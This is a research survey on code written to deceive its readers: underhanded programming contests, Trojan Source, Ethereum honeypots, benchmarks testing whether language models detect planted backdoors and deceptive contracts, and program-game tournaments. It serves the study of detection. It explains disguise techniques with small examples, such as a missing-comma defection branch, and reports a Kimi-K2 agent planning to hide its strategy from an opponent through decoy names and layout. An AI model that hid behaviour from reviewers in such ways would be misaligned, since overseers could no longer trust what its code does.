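Sam Blackburn's program won the 2009 Underhanded C Contest. *The 6th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (Craver, 2013) explains that the program handles airline baggage records and replaces swear words in their comments with milder versions. The list of words and replacements lacks one comma. C joins adjacent strings that have no comma between them, so the replacement for "damn" is nine characters long instead of four. The comment then overflows into the next field, which marks the record for deletion. An angry ticket agent can therefore make a bag's record disappear by swearing in its comment. The trick works because people skim a list once they have seen its pattern.

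The 2015 task was to write a nuclear inspection program that compares a radiation scan of a warhead with a reference scan and answers yes or no, but lets a fake warhead pass. Linus Åkesson's winning entry of about 60 lines appears to make a standard comparison. But one of its files defines the number type `float_t` as 8 bytes long, while another uses the system's 4-byte definition. The second file therefore reads each number as two, so it checks only the first half of the scan, and large differences between readings shrink to small ones. A country can cheat by leaving a little fissile material in the warhead and adding something else that shows up in the second half of the scan, so that the total energy looks normal. The comparison code itself is correct, and a reader misses the bug by assuming that `float_t` means the same thing in both files.

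*Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022) reports that none of the judges found the trick in the winning entry without the author's explanation. The entry, by Tynan Richards, is an exchange for digital tokens whose administrator collects a fee. A new fee appears to take effect only after seven days, which would give customers time to withdraw their money. In one statement, the code lists a call to a function that collects what is due at the old fee, followed by a call to a function that sets the new fee. Solidity usually runs such calls from left to right, but it runs them from right to left in this kind of statement, so the new fee applies at once. Because the fee has no upper limit, the administrator can take everything in the exchange.

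Solidity's documentation describes this behavior. The judges knew the contract contained a trick and found seven lesser weaknesses, but they missed the main one. Heintel adds that a good unit test would have exposed it, as would a fuzzer, which runs code on many generated inputs.

### When the screen shows a different program

The 2020 winner, a contract by Robert M C Forster, appears to guarantee that a month will pass between the proposal of an upgrade and the upgrade itself. Knowing every rule of Solidity would not have been enough to read it correctly. The language's developers explained that a comment in the code contains invisible characters that reverse the direction of text (Solidity, 2020). Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes these characters for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. They make an editor display part of a line in the wrong order. The reader sees the day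 and the month in their proper places, but the compiler receives them swapped, so the upgrade happens much earlier than expected.

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described the general attack in *Trojan Source* (2021) and showed that it works in many languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust. Rust's developers soon released a compiler version that rejects the characters the attack relies on by default, and GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain them. A mechanical check works well because legitimate code rarely needs these characters.

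A language model receives characters in the order the file stores them, as a compiler does, so reversed text may fool it less often than it fools people. Lookalike letters, which Boucher and Anderson also discuss, could still fool a model. A strategy program that returns the Cyrillic letter С instead of the Latin C looks cooperative, but the move is invalid and counts as defection if the rules treat invalid moves as D.

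### Contracts that trap their readers

A *honeypot* is a smart contract that seems to contain a mistake through which anyone can withdraw its money, provided they first pay some in. A second, hidden mechanism blocks the withdrawal. The author then collects the reader's payment together with the money that served as bait. Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State (2019), in *The Art of The Scam*, identified eight techniques for building such traps. One of them, rewritten here in the style of Python, is only two lines long:

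```
if payment >= contract_balance:
    send(payer, contract_balance + payment)
```

Suppose the contract holds 1 ether, the currency of Ethereum. A reader who understands the condition but compares the payment with the balance before it arrived pays in 1 ether and expects to get 2 back. But Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before the code runs, so the program compares 1 with 2 and sends nothing. For any starting balance b above zero, no payment v can satisfy v ≥ b + v.

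Ferreira Torres and colleagues group the techniques by what they exploit. The table counts the honeypots that they confirmed by reading the source code.

| What the technique exploits | Techniques | Confirmed honeypots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine that runs contracts | 1 | 20 | The balance already includes the payment |
| The Solidity compiler | 4 | 86 | Two variables called `owner` are separate, so a reader who takes over one gains nothing |
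| Etherscan, a website that displays contracts | 3 | 176 | The author has changed a setting through a transaction that the site does not list |

More than 60% of the confirmed honeypots relied on the website. In the last row's example, a reader can understand every line of the contract and still lose money, because the outcome depends on a stored value and the site doesn't show that it has changed.

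The researchers scanned 2,019,434 contracts from August 2015 to October 2018, of which 151,935 were distinct. Their tool, HoneyBadger, works out the possible paths through a contract and looks for signs of the eight techniques. It flagged 460 distinct contracts, or 690 including copies. Source code was available for 323 of the 460, and 282 of those were real honeypots, a precision of 87%. The tool can't find techniques outside its list, so the true number may be higher. Two honeypots that used the same technique could share as little as 11% of their compiled code, so searching for copies of known traps would miss many. *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019) proposed training a classifier on contracts and their transactions.

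The 282 honeypots took money from 240 Ethereum accounts. After costs and fees, their creators made a profit of 257 ether, worth about $90,000 when they withdrew it, so the victims must have lost somewhat more. About 37% of the honeypots caught anyone. Most of those caught a single victim, though one caught 97. Eight accounts lost money to more than one honeypot, and four honeypots caught victims even after someone had commented on them on Etherscan, where most comments on honeypots were warnings.

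These figures don't give an error rate for readers, because nobody knows how many people read a honeypot and avoided it. The study also infers from the transactions who the victims were, and some of them may have thought they were entering a fair lottery. The sums are small, and the data end in 2018.

Honeypots still add something the contests lack, because their victims staked their own money, whereas contest judges expect a trick and lose nothing if they miss it. Most of these traps work only on someone who has studied the code or the contract's history closely enough to notice the bait, and the author exploits that person's confidence in what they read. A disguised defector in a program game exploits a player in the same way. In a single round, a player who defected without reading the program would do better than one who read it, believed it and cooperated.

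An opponent program can also offer bait, as a honeypot does, by looking like a constant cooperator, which invites the reader to defect in every round. If the program is actually grim trigger, the reader would lose through greed, which Ferreira Torres and colleagues mention as one reason honeypots succeed.

Testing a contract first does not always expose a trap. One honeypot places its decisive code after a long row of spaces, beyond the right edge of Etherscan's display. That code also checks the number of blocks in the chain to distinguish Ethereum's main network from its test networks, which have fewer. On a test network the contract pays out as promised, so a reader who tries it there becomes more confident in it. Testing the round-10 program for only nine rounds would create the same false confidence.

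### What the disguises have in common

Many of these programs depend on a rule of the programming language that few readers think about, and the trick often copies a mistake that programmers make by accident. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) describes a 2003 attempt to slip malicious code into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The attacker wrote `=`, which changes a value, in place of `==`, which compares two values. Programmers who make this mistake themselves are likely to miss it when they read other people's code.

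The cause also tends to be far from the effect. Åkesson's comparison goes wrong because of a definition in another file, and Blackburn's record disappears because of a list of swear words. A reader who checks only the lines that produce the answer finds nothing wrong. In a strategy program, those lines return C or D, and the variables they test may have been set much earlier.

Each part also has an innocent explanation. A missing comma looks like a typing error. A runner-up in the 2009 contest confused the character `0` with the code that marks the end of a string, and surrounded the error with clumsy code to make it pass for a beginner's mistake. Even a reader who finds such a bug can't be sure that the author intended it. The author's intent makes no difference to a player choosing a single move, because the program will defect either way. It matters in repeated games where players can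 replace their programs, since an honest author would correct the mistake and a dishonest one would look for another trick.

One of the judges quoted in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024* (Mehta, 2024) says that strange design choices are usually the first clue to a hidden bug, although he admits that they are hard to tell from clever optimizations. Judging strategy programs this way would produce false suspicion, because the honest lookup-table strategies in the Axelrod library look stranger than most of the contest winners.

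### From C and Solidity to short strategy programs

Some of the tricks don't work in Python, the language of most of the strategy programs discussed so far. A Python program can't overwrite a neighboring field by writing past the end of a string, and using `=` in place of `==` in an `if` statement is a syntax error. About a third of the entries to the 2015 C contest used calculations with undefined results, such as 0/0, which produce a special value that makes later comparisons false. But ordinary Python stops with an error when a program divides by zero.

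Python has traps of its own. Wheeler describes a program that uses `//`, which starts a comment in many languages but divides in Python. He opened it in an editor that colors comments differently from code and did not notice the difference. Python also joins neighboring strings, as C does, so Blackburn's missing comma works in a strategy program:

```
PEACEFUL = ["1", "2", "3", "4", "5", "6", "7", "8", "9" "10"]

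def grim_trigger(my_history, opp_history):
    current_round = str(len(opp_history) + 1)
    if current_round in PEACEFUL and "D" not in opp_history:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

This invented program appears to cooperate for all ten rounds unless its opponent defects. Because of the missing comma, the last item in the list is "910" instead of "9" and "10", so the program defects in those two rounds and beats a constant cooperator by 34 points to 24. Its only odd feature is that it stores round numbers as text. Forster's contract had a similar flaw, since it stored a month and a day where most programmers would use a single timestamp.

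Keeping programs short does little to prevent this kind of deception. Åkesson's entry has about 60 lines and Blackburn's has 99, while the programs in SPARC average 76. A ten-line strategy leaves less room to separate a cause from its effect, but this example needs only one missing character. Writing a deceptive strategy program is also easier in one respect than writing a contest entry, because the last round of a match can serve as the trigger. A contest entrant has to invent a condition that someone can bring about on purpose but that rarely occurs by accident.

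A full trial match would reveal such a defection. Several honeypots avoid detection by checking who is calling them, so that the withdrawal works only for the author. A strategy program can do the same only if it receives its opponent's source code rather than just the record of moves. It could then cooperate with the well-known strategies that a tester is likely to try, and defect only when the code it receives belongs to the player it is meant to cheat.

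## Tests of whether models find planted behavior

The contest judges and honeypot victims were people. A language model might do better, especially if told to look for a trick. No published benchmark appears to test whether models can find hidden defection branches in strategy programs. The nearest evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have asked models to find flaws in functions, hidden withdrawals in smart contracts, and backdoors (hidden features that give an attacker access to a program).

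### Why a test needs a harmless twin

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful programs that a reader flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless programs that the reader flags. A reader that flags everything detects every harmful program without understanding any of them. A paired test reveals this by matching each harmful program with a nearly identical harmless one, which such a reader also flags.

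Changing the first condition of the program that defects in round 10 from `len(opp_history) > 8` to `len(opp_history) > 9` gives a second program in which the branch never runs. A reader can respond to the two programs in four ways.

| Flags `> 8` | Flags `> 9` | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The reader worked out when the branch runs |
| Yes | Yes | It distrusts any extra condition |
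| No | No | It missed the condition or thought it harmless |
| No | Yes | It got the pair backwards |

A reader that flags each program with probability p, whatever the code does, gets a share p(1 − p) of the pairs right and the same share backwards. The share right minus the share backwards is then zero for every p, so this difference measures how much the verdict depends on the code. It also equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

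Duclaux and colleagues prove that a program game reduces to the ordinary game without readable code if a player can change its program's behavior in any way without changing what the opponent observes. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. A player who relies on a reader that gives both twins the same verdict can't respond to the difference between them.

### Flawed functions and their repairs

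Most paired tests use accidental security flaws. PrimeVul, a 2024 collection, introduced the method by pairing vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions. Its test set has 435 pairs, and the functions in each pair share at least 80% of their text, according to *AEGIS* (2026). In 2024, GPT-4 got 12.9% of the pairs right when it reasoned step by step.

Newer models have not improved much on that. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources. The table gives percentages for six of them. The detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from the published outcomes.

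| Model | Detection | False alarms | Difference | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4 | 56.7 | 21.7 | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0 | 55.2 | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 55.5 | 9.5 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3 | 44.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 2.6 | 8.2 |

GPT-5.2 detected the most flaws, but it also flagged 84% of the repaired functions. Its F1 score of 0.67 was the best among the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk accessed through an API, but flagging every function would also give a score of 0.67. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between the number of pairs judged correctly and the number judged backwards was not statistically significant. Nearly all the models gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than independent guesses would, so their verdicts depended mostly on the code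 that the two functions share.

In *TREAT*, Gao and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs right, which conflicts sharply with the results above. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both functions in 72.4% of pairs. A model that gets 90.8% of pairs right must label at least 90.8% of the individual functions correctly, but the best accuracy in *TREAT*'s single-function test was 69.5%. A different setup, such as showing the model both functions together, might explain the gap. Cichoń and Dmitruk put the best result for an untuned model on any released set of pairs at about 22%, so the 90.8% needs independent confirmation.

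The test may also cause some of the low scores. Whether a function is vulnerable can depend on code elsewhere in the project, which the model doesn't see, and nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. A strategy program is usually complete, and running it shows whether it defects. Both differences should raise scores on strategy programs. But a pair such as `> 8` and `> 9` differs by a single character, so a model that judges by the shared text would fail there too.

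### Backdoors in compiled programs

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma. The researchers added backdoors to open-source network programs and gave models only the compiled files, along with tools for analysing them. In most tasks, a model had to give the location of the function containing the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 49% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. On clean programs, the models reported problems that weren't there 28% of the time.

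A model can have a high detection rate and few false alarms. Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. These false-alarm rates are rough because only some of the 33 tasks use clean programs.

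A model can also have a low false-alarm rate because it flags almost nothing. The program in Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative* task has no backdoor, and models correctly reported this in 97% of runs. GPT-5 was right in all of its runs, but it found only 2% of the backdoors in the other programs.

Some failures came after a model had found the right code. Grabowski and colleagues added seven lines to a program so that it would execute any command in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found these lines but assumed they belonged to an ordinary feature and didn't check where the command came from. A reader in a program game could similarly notice a defection near the end of a match and excuse it as a sensible precaution. Asking the reader in which rounds the program defects, rather than whether it looks suspicious, would leave less room for this mistake.

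Compiled code is harder to read than Python because it has lost most of its names and structure. Models should therefore find backdoors more often in strategy programs than in BinaryAudit, if the backdoors are equally well hidden. BinaryAudit's backdoors weren't especially well hidden, and Grabowski and colleagues expected a skilled person to find them relatively easily.

### Contracts built to deceive a model

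The closest match to a hostile opponent program is a set of 13 smart contracts designed to mislead a model. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) tested 22 models on them and collected 8,528 usable answers. Nine contracts contain a disguised way for the owner to take everyone's deposits, two contain an undisguised one, and two contain none. The models, which saw only compiled code, detected 41.0% of the undisguised withdrawals and 21.0% of the disguised ones.

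One disguised contract has a harmless counterpart with almost the same structure. The models rated the harmful contract as at least medium risk 69.2% of the time and the harmless one 69.3% of the time. They described the harmful contract's real withdrawal mechanism in 49.4% of answers, and claimed that the harmless one had such a mechanism in 6.8%. Asking for a specific mechanism therefore helped distinguish these two contracts, while asking for a general risk rating did not.

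However, under Schefold's judging method, the model accepted the mechanism as legitimate in 63% of those correct descriptions, often citing a fake audit report inside the contract. Only about 18% of answers both described the withdrawal correctly and warned about it.

The models did far better with source code. In a smaller comparison, with eight models and eight contracts, detection rose from 41.7% on compiled code to 97.9% on source code. This comparison leaves out the contract with the lowest detection rate because it exists only in compiled form. In the disguised contract that has a harmless twin, the models found the withdrawal in all 40 runs, though five of those answers understated the danger. They raised a false alarm on the twin in 1 of 40 runs.

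This result is the most encouraging one for strategy programs because the models saw complete source code written to deceive them. Accidental flaws may be harder to recognize than a contract that sends everyone's money to its owner. A hidden branch falls between the two in difficulty, since its effect (returning D) is plain but its trigger can depend on an exact count.

*TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 269 real token contracts that trap ordinary investors, for example by blocking sales under a hidden condition. Its system extracts possible paths through a contract and prompts a model to judge whether each one departs from normal behavior. On average across DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found 85.4% of the traps, and 81.8% of its reports were correct. Because all 269 contracts are malicious, an incorrect report means that the system named a kind of trap the contract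 doesn't contain, and the figures don't show how often it would flag a legitimate contract.

The analysis that connects different parts of a contract helped most when one function set a value and another acted on it. The GPT-5 version found 76% of the traps that manipulate transaction fees with that analysis and 26% without it. A strategy program that stores a trigger in one method and checks it in another could be hard to detect for the same reason. There appears to be no published test of language models on the older honeypots that HoneyBadger collected.

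### How false alarms add up

The value of an alarm also depends on how common harmful programs are. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a search of about 120,000 code repositories with a system that uses a language model. The system flagged 1,553 as potentially malicious, and manual review rejected 502 of those. The false-alarm rate was only about 0.4%, but nearly a third of the alarms were false because few of the repositories were malicious. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) uses the same reasoning in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* to argue for checking a model's evidence with ordinary software rather than asking the model whether a flaw is real.

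Suppose that 10 out of 100 opponent programs contain a hidden branch. A reader with GPT-5.2's detection and false-alarm rates on the repaired functions would flag about 9 of those 10 and 75 of the 90 others. Only 11% of its alarms would be correct, barely above the 10% base rate. With the rates from Schefold's source-code pair, the reader would flag all 10 and about 2 of the others, so 82% of its alarms would be correct. The second estimate is uncertain because one false alarm in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, which would make more than half of the alarms false.

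Hidden branches are probably more common in hostile opponents' programs than malicious code is in public repositories, because an opponent gains points by planting one. If so, a smaller share of alarms would be wrong at the same false-alarm rate. Tools that run the code can also achieve much lower false-alarm rates. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) reports that Lily, which watches for suspicious system calls, raised false alarms in 17 of 8,640 runs on legitimate code changes.

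### Telling a model that something is hidden

Warning a model makes it more likely to flag a program but may not help it find anything. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different instructions, such as to verify that the code met security standards or to identify security threats. Changing the instructions moved the detection and false-alarm rates by nearly equal amounts, so the share of alarms that were correct hardly changed. Models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw.

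The description of the code's author also mattered, though less on average. A model could miss a flaw when the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, but find it when the same code was attributed to a junior developer. Some models reacted the opposite way. In a program game, a model's verdict may therefore depend on how the opponent is described.

Schefold compared six prompts, one of which warned that contracts may contain deliberately misleading elements. The detection rate for the disguised contracts was between 19.4% and 22.6% with all six. This fits with Shahriar and colleagues' result, because Schefold counted a detection only if the model described the real mechanism, not if it only gave a more suspicious verdict. On the contract with the fake audit report, a prompt with a detailed checklist led to 45 answers that described a mechanism the contract doesn't contain,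 compared with 2 to 9 for each of the other prompts.

All of these prompts mention security or risk, so neither study measures how often a model notices planted behavior when asked only what a program does. SPARC's question is closer to that case because it doesn't suggest that the author has hidden anything. Adding a warning to it would probably reduce false trust and increase false suspicion. Only a test with harmless twins could show whether the warning made the reader better at telling the programs apart.

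### Short programs from hostile authors

Long programs make planted code harder to find. The programs in BinaryAudit often have hundreds or thousands of functions, while a backdoor may take only a dozen lines. Grabowski and colleagues report that models did better on small files and often examined functions at random or searched for obvious keywords. The evidence from contracts is weaker. Cutting one disguised contract from 9.5 to 6.7 kilobytes raised detection from 2.3% to 14.7%, but Schefold found no relation between size and detection across all nine disguised contracts.

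Strategy programs as short as those in SPARC should make planted behavior easier to detect, but only because a model is less likely to overlook the relevant line. A model that sees `len(opp_history) > 8` still has to work out whether the history ever gets that long, and a short program doesn't make that easier.

Models find planted behavior less often when its author tries to hide it from them. While developing the contracts, Schefold tested each one against Claude Opus and designed the next one to avoid the clues Opus had used. Opus still had the highest detection rate on the disguised contracts, at 73.0% without extended reasoning and 75.6% with it, while most of the 22 models stayed below 15%. On two other contracts, which a model from another company wrote, 20 models had average detection rates of 44% and 37%, and Opus found the withdrawal every time.

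These averages include contracts that failed to fool Opus. An opponent who can test revisions of a program on the reader's own model would submit only a version that the model misses. The detection rate against that opponent could be close to zero, even if the reader finds three quarters of the disguised programs in a benchmark.

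## Tournaments and repeated play with visible code

In the tests described so far, a model judges an opponent's program, and its judgment is marked right or wrong. In a tournament, the result is a score, and the model's judgment affects that score only through the resulting moves. This makes tournaments closer to a real program game, but a player can also gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to how well it reads the opponent's code.

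### Two tournaments between human programmers

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Each of the 21 submitted programs played every other program once. In each match, a program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. No language models took part. Entrants could not see their opponents' code in advance, so only the programs could examine it, and many simply ran it.

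Mennen's report, *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* (2013), confirms that the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. A commenter reran the tournament 100 times and published the average scores. The descriptions in the table come partly from other commenters who examined the programs.

| Program | What it did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
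| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | Defected in every match | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn | Defected against all but the constant cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
| Three constant cooperators | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

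Luck explains much of the official ranking. The three constant cooperators behaved identically, yet their official scores differed by up to 4 points. Only 5 points separated the winner from fourth place. In the reruns, the three random programs came third, sixth and seventh.

The reruns are still weak evidence that reading an opponent's code improves a program's score, because the two programs that did best defected against almost every opponent. selbram wrote a program to copy the moves of opponents that seriously simulated it, and expected it to meet many of them. It met few and never cooperated, and a commenter who checked its matches concluded that a program that always defected would have done about as well. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection.

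Some programs did badly because their rules for inspecting code were crude. The program that finished last, both officially and in the reruns, searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine", "eval" and "thread". A constant defector contains none of these words, so the program cooperated with it. Another entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code itself. Even programs that worked as intended had trouble with the random players, because a random player may make a different move in the match than it made in the simulation.

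A different organizer ran a second tournament in 2014, with 11 entries and matches of 100 rounds. Although it is often grouped with the first, its programs could not see each other's source code. Instead, each program could call a built-in function that ran its opponent from any chosen record of moves. The organizer deliberately provided less information than source code so that programs would have to make an educated guess from a limited number of simulations. The organizer also chose Haskell because it makes it easy to restrict what a program can do. Entrants could call a ready-made timer to stop a simulation that ran too long, whereas in 2013 the four longest programs had each needed multithreading to do this.

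Two programs tied for first place in 2014. Both simulated the opponent and cooperated if the simulation showed that it would punish a defection. The organizer reran the tournament 1,000 times, and in 963 runs the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. One winner's author thought that plain tit-for-tat, which simulates nothing, would have done about as well against these opponents. The most elaborate entry used nearly 500 lines to sort opponents into many types of behavior. It never survived the first elimination and always defected against its own copy.

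### Rewriting programs over ten matches

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced the human programmers with a language model that could revise its program after each match. Two agents, both running Kimi-K2, played ten matches in a row. Before each match, an agent received the history of earlier matches and its opponent's previous program, wrote a strategy in ordinary language, and then turned it into Python. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

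The two games were the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's color. The cooperative strategy is therefore to take only coins of one's own color. Training exposes language models to many strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Coin Game they have to invent more of the strategy themselves.

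The agents had one of three objectives:

- Payoff maximizers had to maximize their own score.
- Cooperative maximizers had to do the same as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving their opponents.
- Deceptive maximizers could also mislead opponents through the logic or presentation of their code.

The deceptive agents didn't score substantially more than their opponents. All three types did best against cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modeled a population in which types with above-average scores become more common. In the Coin Game, ordinary payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

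These results don't show that the agents recognized deceptive code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten matches, and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat that responded to the record of moves instead of inspecting the opponent's code. Tit-for-tat loses at most one round to a defector, however well the defector disguises its code, so misreading that code does little harm to a player that uses tit-for-tat.

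The experiment also gave the deceivers few opportunities. The prompt for writing the Python code prohibited comments, and comments had misled many models in the experiments on ordinary programs. A disguised program could influence the other agent's plans only for the next match, when that program might no longer be in use.

### A plan to hide a search

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print in full the plan and program of one deceptive agent from the ninth match of a Coin Game. The agent, playing blue, had concluded that its opponent followed a fixed greedy rule and usually headed for the red coin. It planned to exploit this with a one-step look-ahead. For each of its possible moves, the program would predict the opponent's reply, calculate both players' points, and choose the move with the best point difference.

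The agent also planned to conceal the search because the opponent would see the code before the next match. The program it delivered carried out little of this plan.

| Plan | Delivered program |
|---|---|
| A decoy function, `naive_greedy_move`, that looks like a simple greedy rule | Absent |
| A comment calling the program a slightly improved greedy heuristic | No comments |
| Vague names for the search functions, such as `score_after` and `future_board` | Only `score_after` appears |
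| Two helper functions copied from the opponent's code, to look familiar | Functions with those names appear |
| No exposed search loop | The loop is in plain view at the end |

The rule against comments explains why the false comment is missing, but the coding prompt did not prohibit a decoy function. A careful reader could understand the program the opponent received by following its last dozen lines. The case therefore shows that a model can plan to deceive a reader, but the delivered code is a poor test of whether a reader would be deceived.

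It is also unclear how often the agents deceived anyone. GPT-4o judged the programs and labeled some as feints, meaning that they seemed designed mainly to mislead. Only deceptive agents produced feints with any frequency. But GPT-4o was given each agent's written plan as well as its code, so it could have labeled a program a feint because of a trick that was in the plan but not in the code.

The delivered program also appears to pass the two coins to the greedy rule in the wrong order when it simulates the opponent. The variable names indicate that the helper function returns the player's own coin first. If so, the simulated opponent almost always heads for the blue coin, although according to the plan the real one usually prefers red. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't print the opponent's program, so we can't check whether the agent read it correctly. Even if it did, its own program would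 have acted on a different prediction from the one in the plan.

### Programs that look for similarity

In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried to make Tennenholtz's exact-copy program less fragile. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar, even if it isn't identical. The model wrote each of the two programs in a match without seeing the other. Over ten matches of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

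These figures imply that the programs cooperated much less often in other situations. Across the ten matches, they cooperated on 342 of 400 moves. Excluding the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation, they cooperated on only 37 of the remaining 94, or 39%. These 94 include every program's first move. Mutual cooperation almost never broke down once it began, but some pairs took time to establish it or never did.

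Comparing code may have contributed little to this stability, because two tit-for-tat programs also keep cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation, without reading each other's code. The prompt encouraged the model to cooperate at first and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback when the analysis of the code was inconclusive. The researchers could have measured what the comparison added by running the same programs again with an unrelated program's text in place of the opponent's code. If the moves had stayed the same, the record of play would explain the cooperation.

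The programs also never played against an opponent written to exploit them. The prompt suggested treating very short code, under about five lines, as a simple strategy and perhaps cooperating with it. A constant defector needs only two lines, so a program that followed this suggestion would make the same mistake as the program that finished last in 2013.

### What access to an opponent's code is worth

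A better way to measure how much reading an opponent's code helps is to have the same model play with and without access to it. Rahmani and colleagues did this in RevengeBench, after testing whether models could reconstruct the code from the opponent's behavior.

In the reconstruction test, twelve models tried to recover 75 programs that language models had written for five competitive games. Each model started from a simple program supplied for the game and revised it over five rounds. It watched the hidden program play and could write opponents designed to provoke informative moves. The score is based on the average difference between the reconstruction's moves and the hidden program's moves in the same situations. Small differences count less than large ones, so a poker program that bets 90 chips where the original bets 100 counts as nearly right. GPT-5 removed 71.9% of the difference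 between the starting program and the hidden one, the most of any model, and GPT-oss-120b removed 33.8%, the least.

These scores use the best version of each model's reconstruction. For 16% to 55% of the hidden programs, depending on the model, the final version was worse than an earlier one. A reconstruction can match every move the model observed and still miss a hidden branch of the program. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that their average may understate the importance of rare situations.

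The researchers then had five models write counter-programs against 20 of the hidden programs, five from each of four games. Each model did this with only the rules, with the rules and the reconstructed code, and with the rules and the true code. In every condition, it could revise its counter-program over five rounds. The experiment consisted of 540 tournaments and about 81,000 simulated games.

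For all five models, the average win rate was lowest without opponent code, higher with the reconstruction and highest with the true code. Since the model and the opponents stayed the same, this is good evidence that the models extracted something useful from the code. The stronger models gained less because, even without the code, they found effective strategies by playing and had made up much of its early advantage by the later rounds. A small gain may therefore mean that a model had little use for the code, even if it read the code perfectly.

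The hidden programs in this test stayed the same and never inspected their challengers, and the games reward winning. The results therefore can't show whether a model would recognize a conditional cooperator and cooperate with it.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) built up a collection of programs for a game by repeatedly asking a model to write a new program that does well against a weighted mix of the earlier ones. They gave the model either the source code of these opponents or a description in ordinary language. In both versions, the model revised its program if it lost on average in trial play. The researchers then tested the programs at repeated rock-paper-scissors and averaged the results of five runs.

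| What the model received | Average return | Exploitability (lower is better) | Return minus exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents' source code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Descriptions of the opponents | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |

Programs that the model wrote from source code had a much higher return than those it wrote from descriptions, but were slightly easier to exploit. The return comes from matches against 43 other strategies from past rock-paper-scissors competitions, so it measures how well the new programs handle opponents that the model had not read about. Source code may have helped because it contained techniques the model could borrow. The search method also mattered. A version that used AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly mutates and selects programs, scored only 25.4 on the combined measure in rock-paper-scissors but did best in a simplified form of poker.

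*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model receives the opponent's current source code, the points its own program earned in play, and the results of tests that check whether that program runs. The model revises its program against a fixed opponent, and then the players exchange roles. The researchers call the model an "approximate interpreter" of the opponent's code, and report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a cooperative task in which players forage on a grid.

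Good responses in these games are limited evidence that a model can read its opponent's code well. In a coordination game, both players benefit from matching their choices, so neither has a reason to disguise its code. The model also learns how each version of its program scored, so it could find a good program by trial and error even if it misread the opponent's code. Testing the model with the same feedback but without the opponent's code would show how much reading the code helped.

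### What scores in play reveal about reading

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that ignores its opponent's code can do almost as well as one that reads it perfectly. The table below compares tit-for-tat, which doesn't read code, with the best possible reply to each program over ten rounds, using the payoffs from earlier sections.

| Opponent program | Tit-for-tat's points | Best reply's points |
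|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 9 | 10 |
| Honest tit-for-tat | 30 | 32 |
| Tit-for-tat that defects in round 10 | 27 | 30 |
| Constant cooperator | 30 | 50 |

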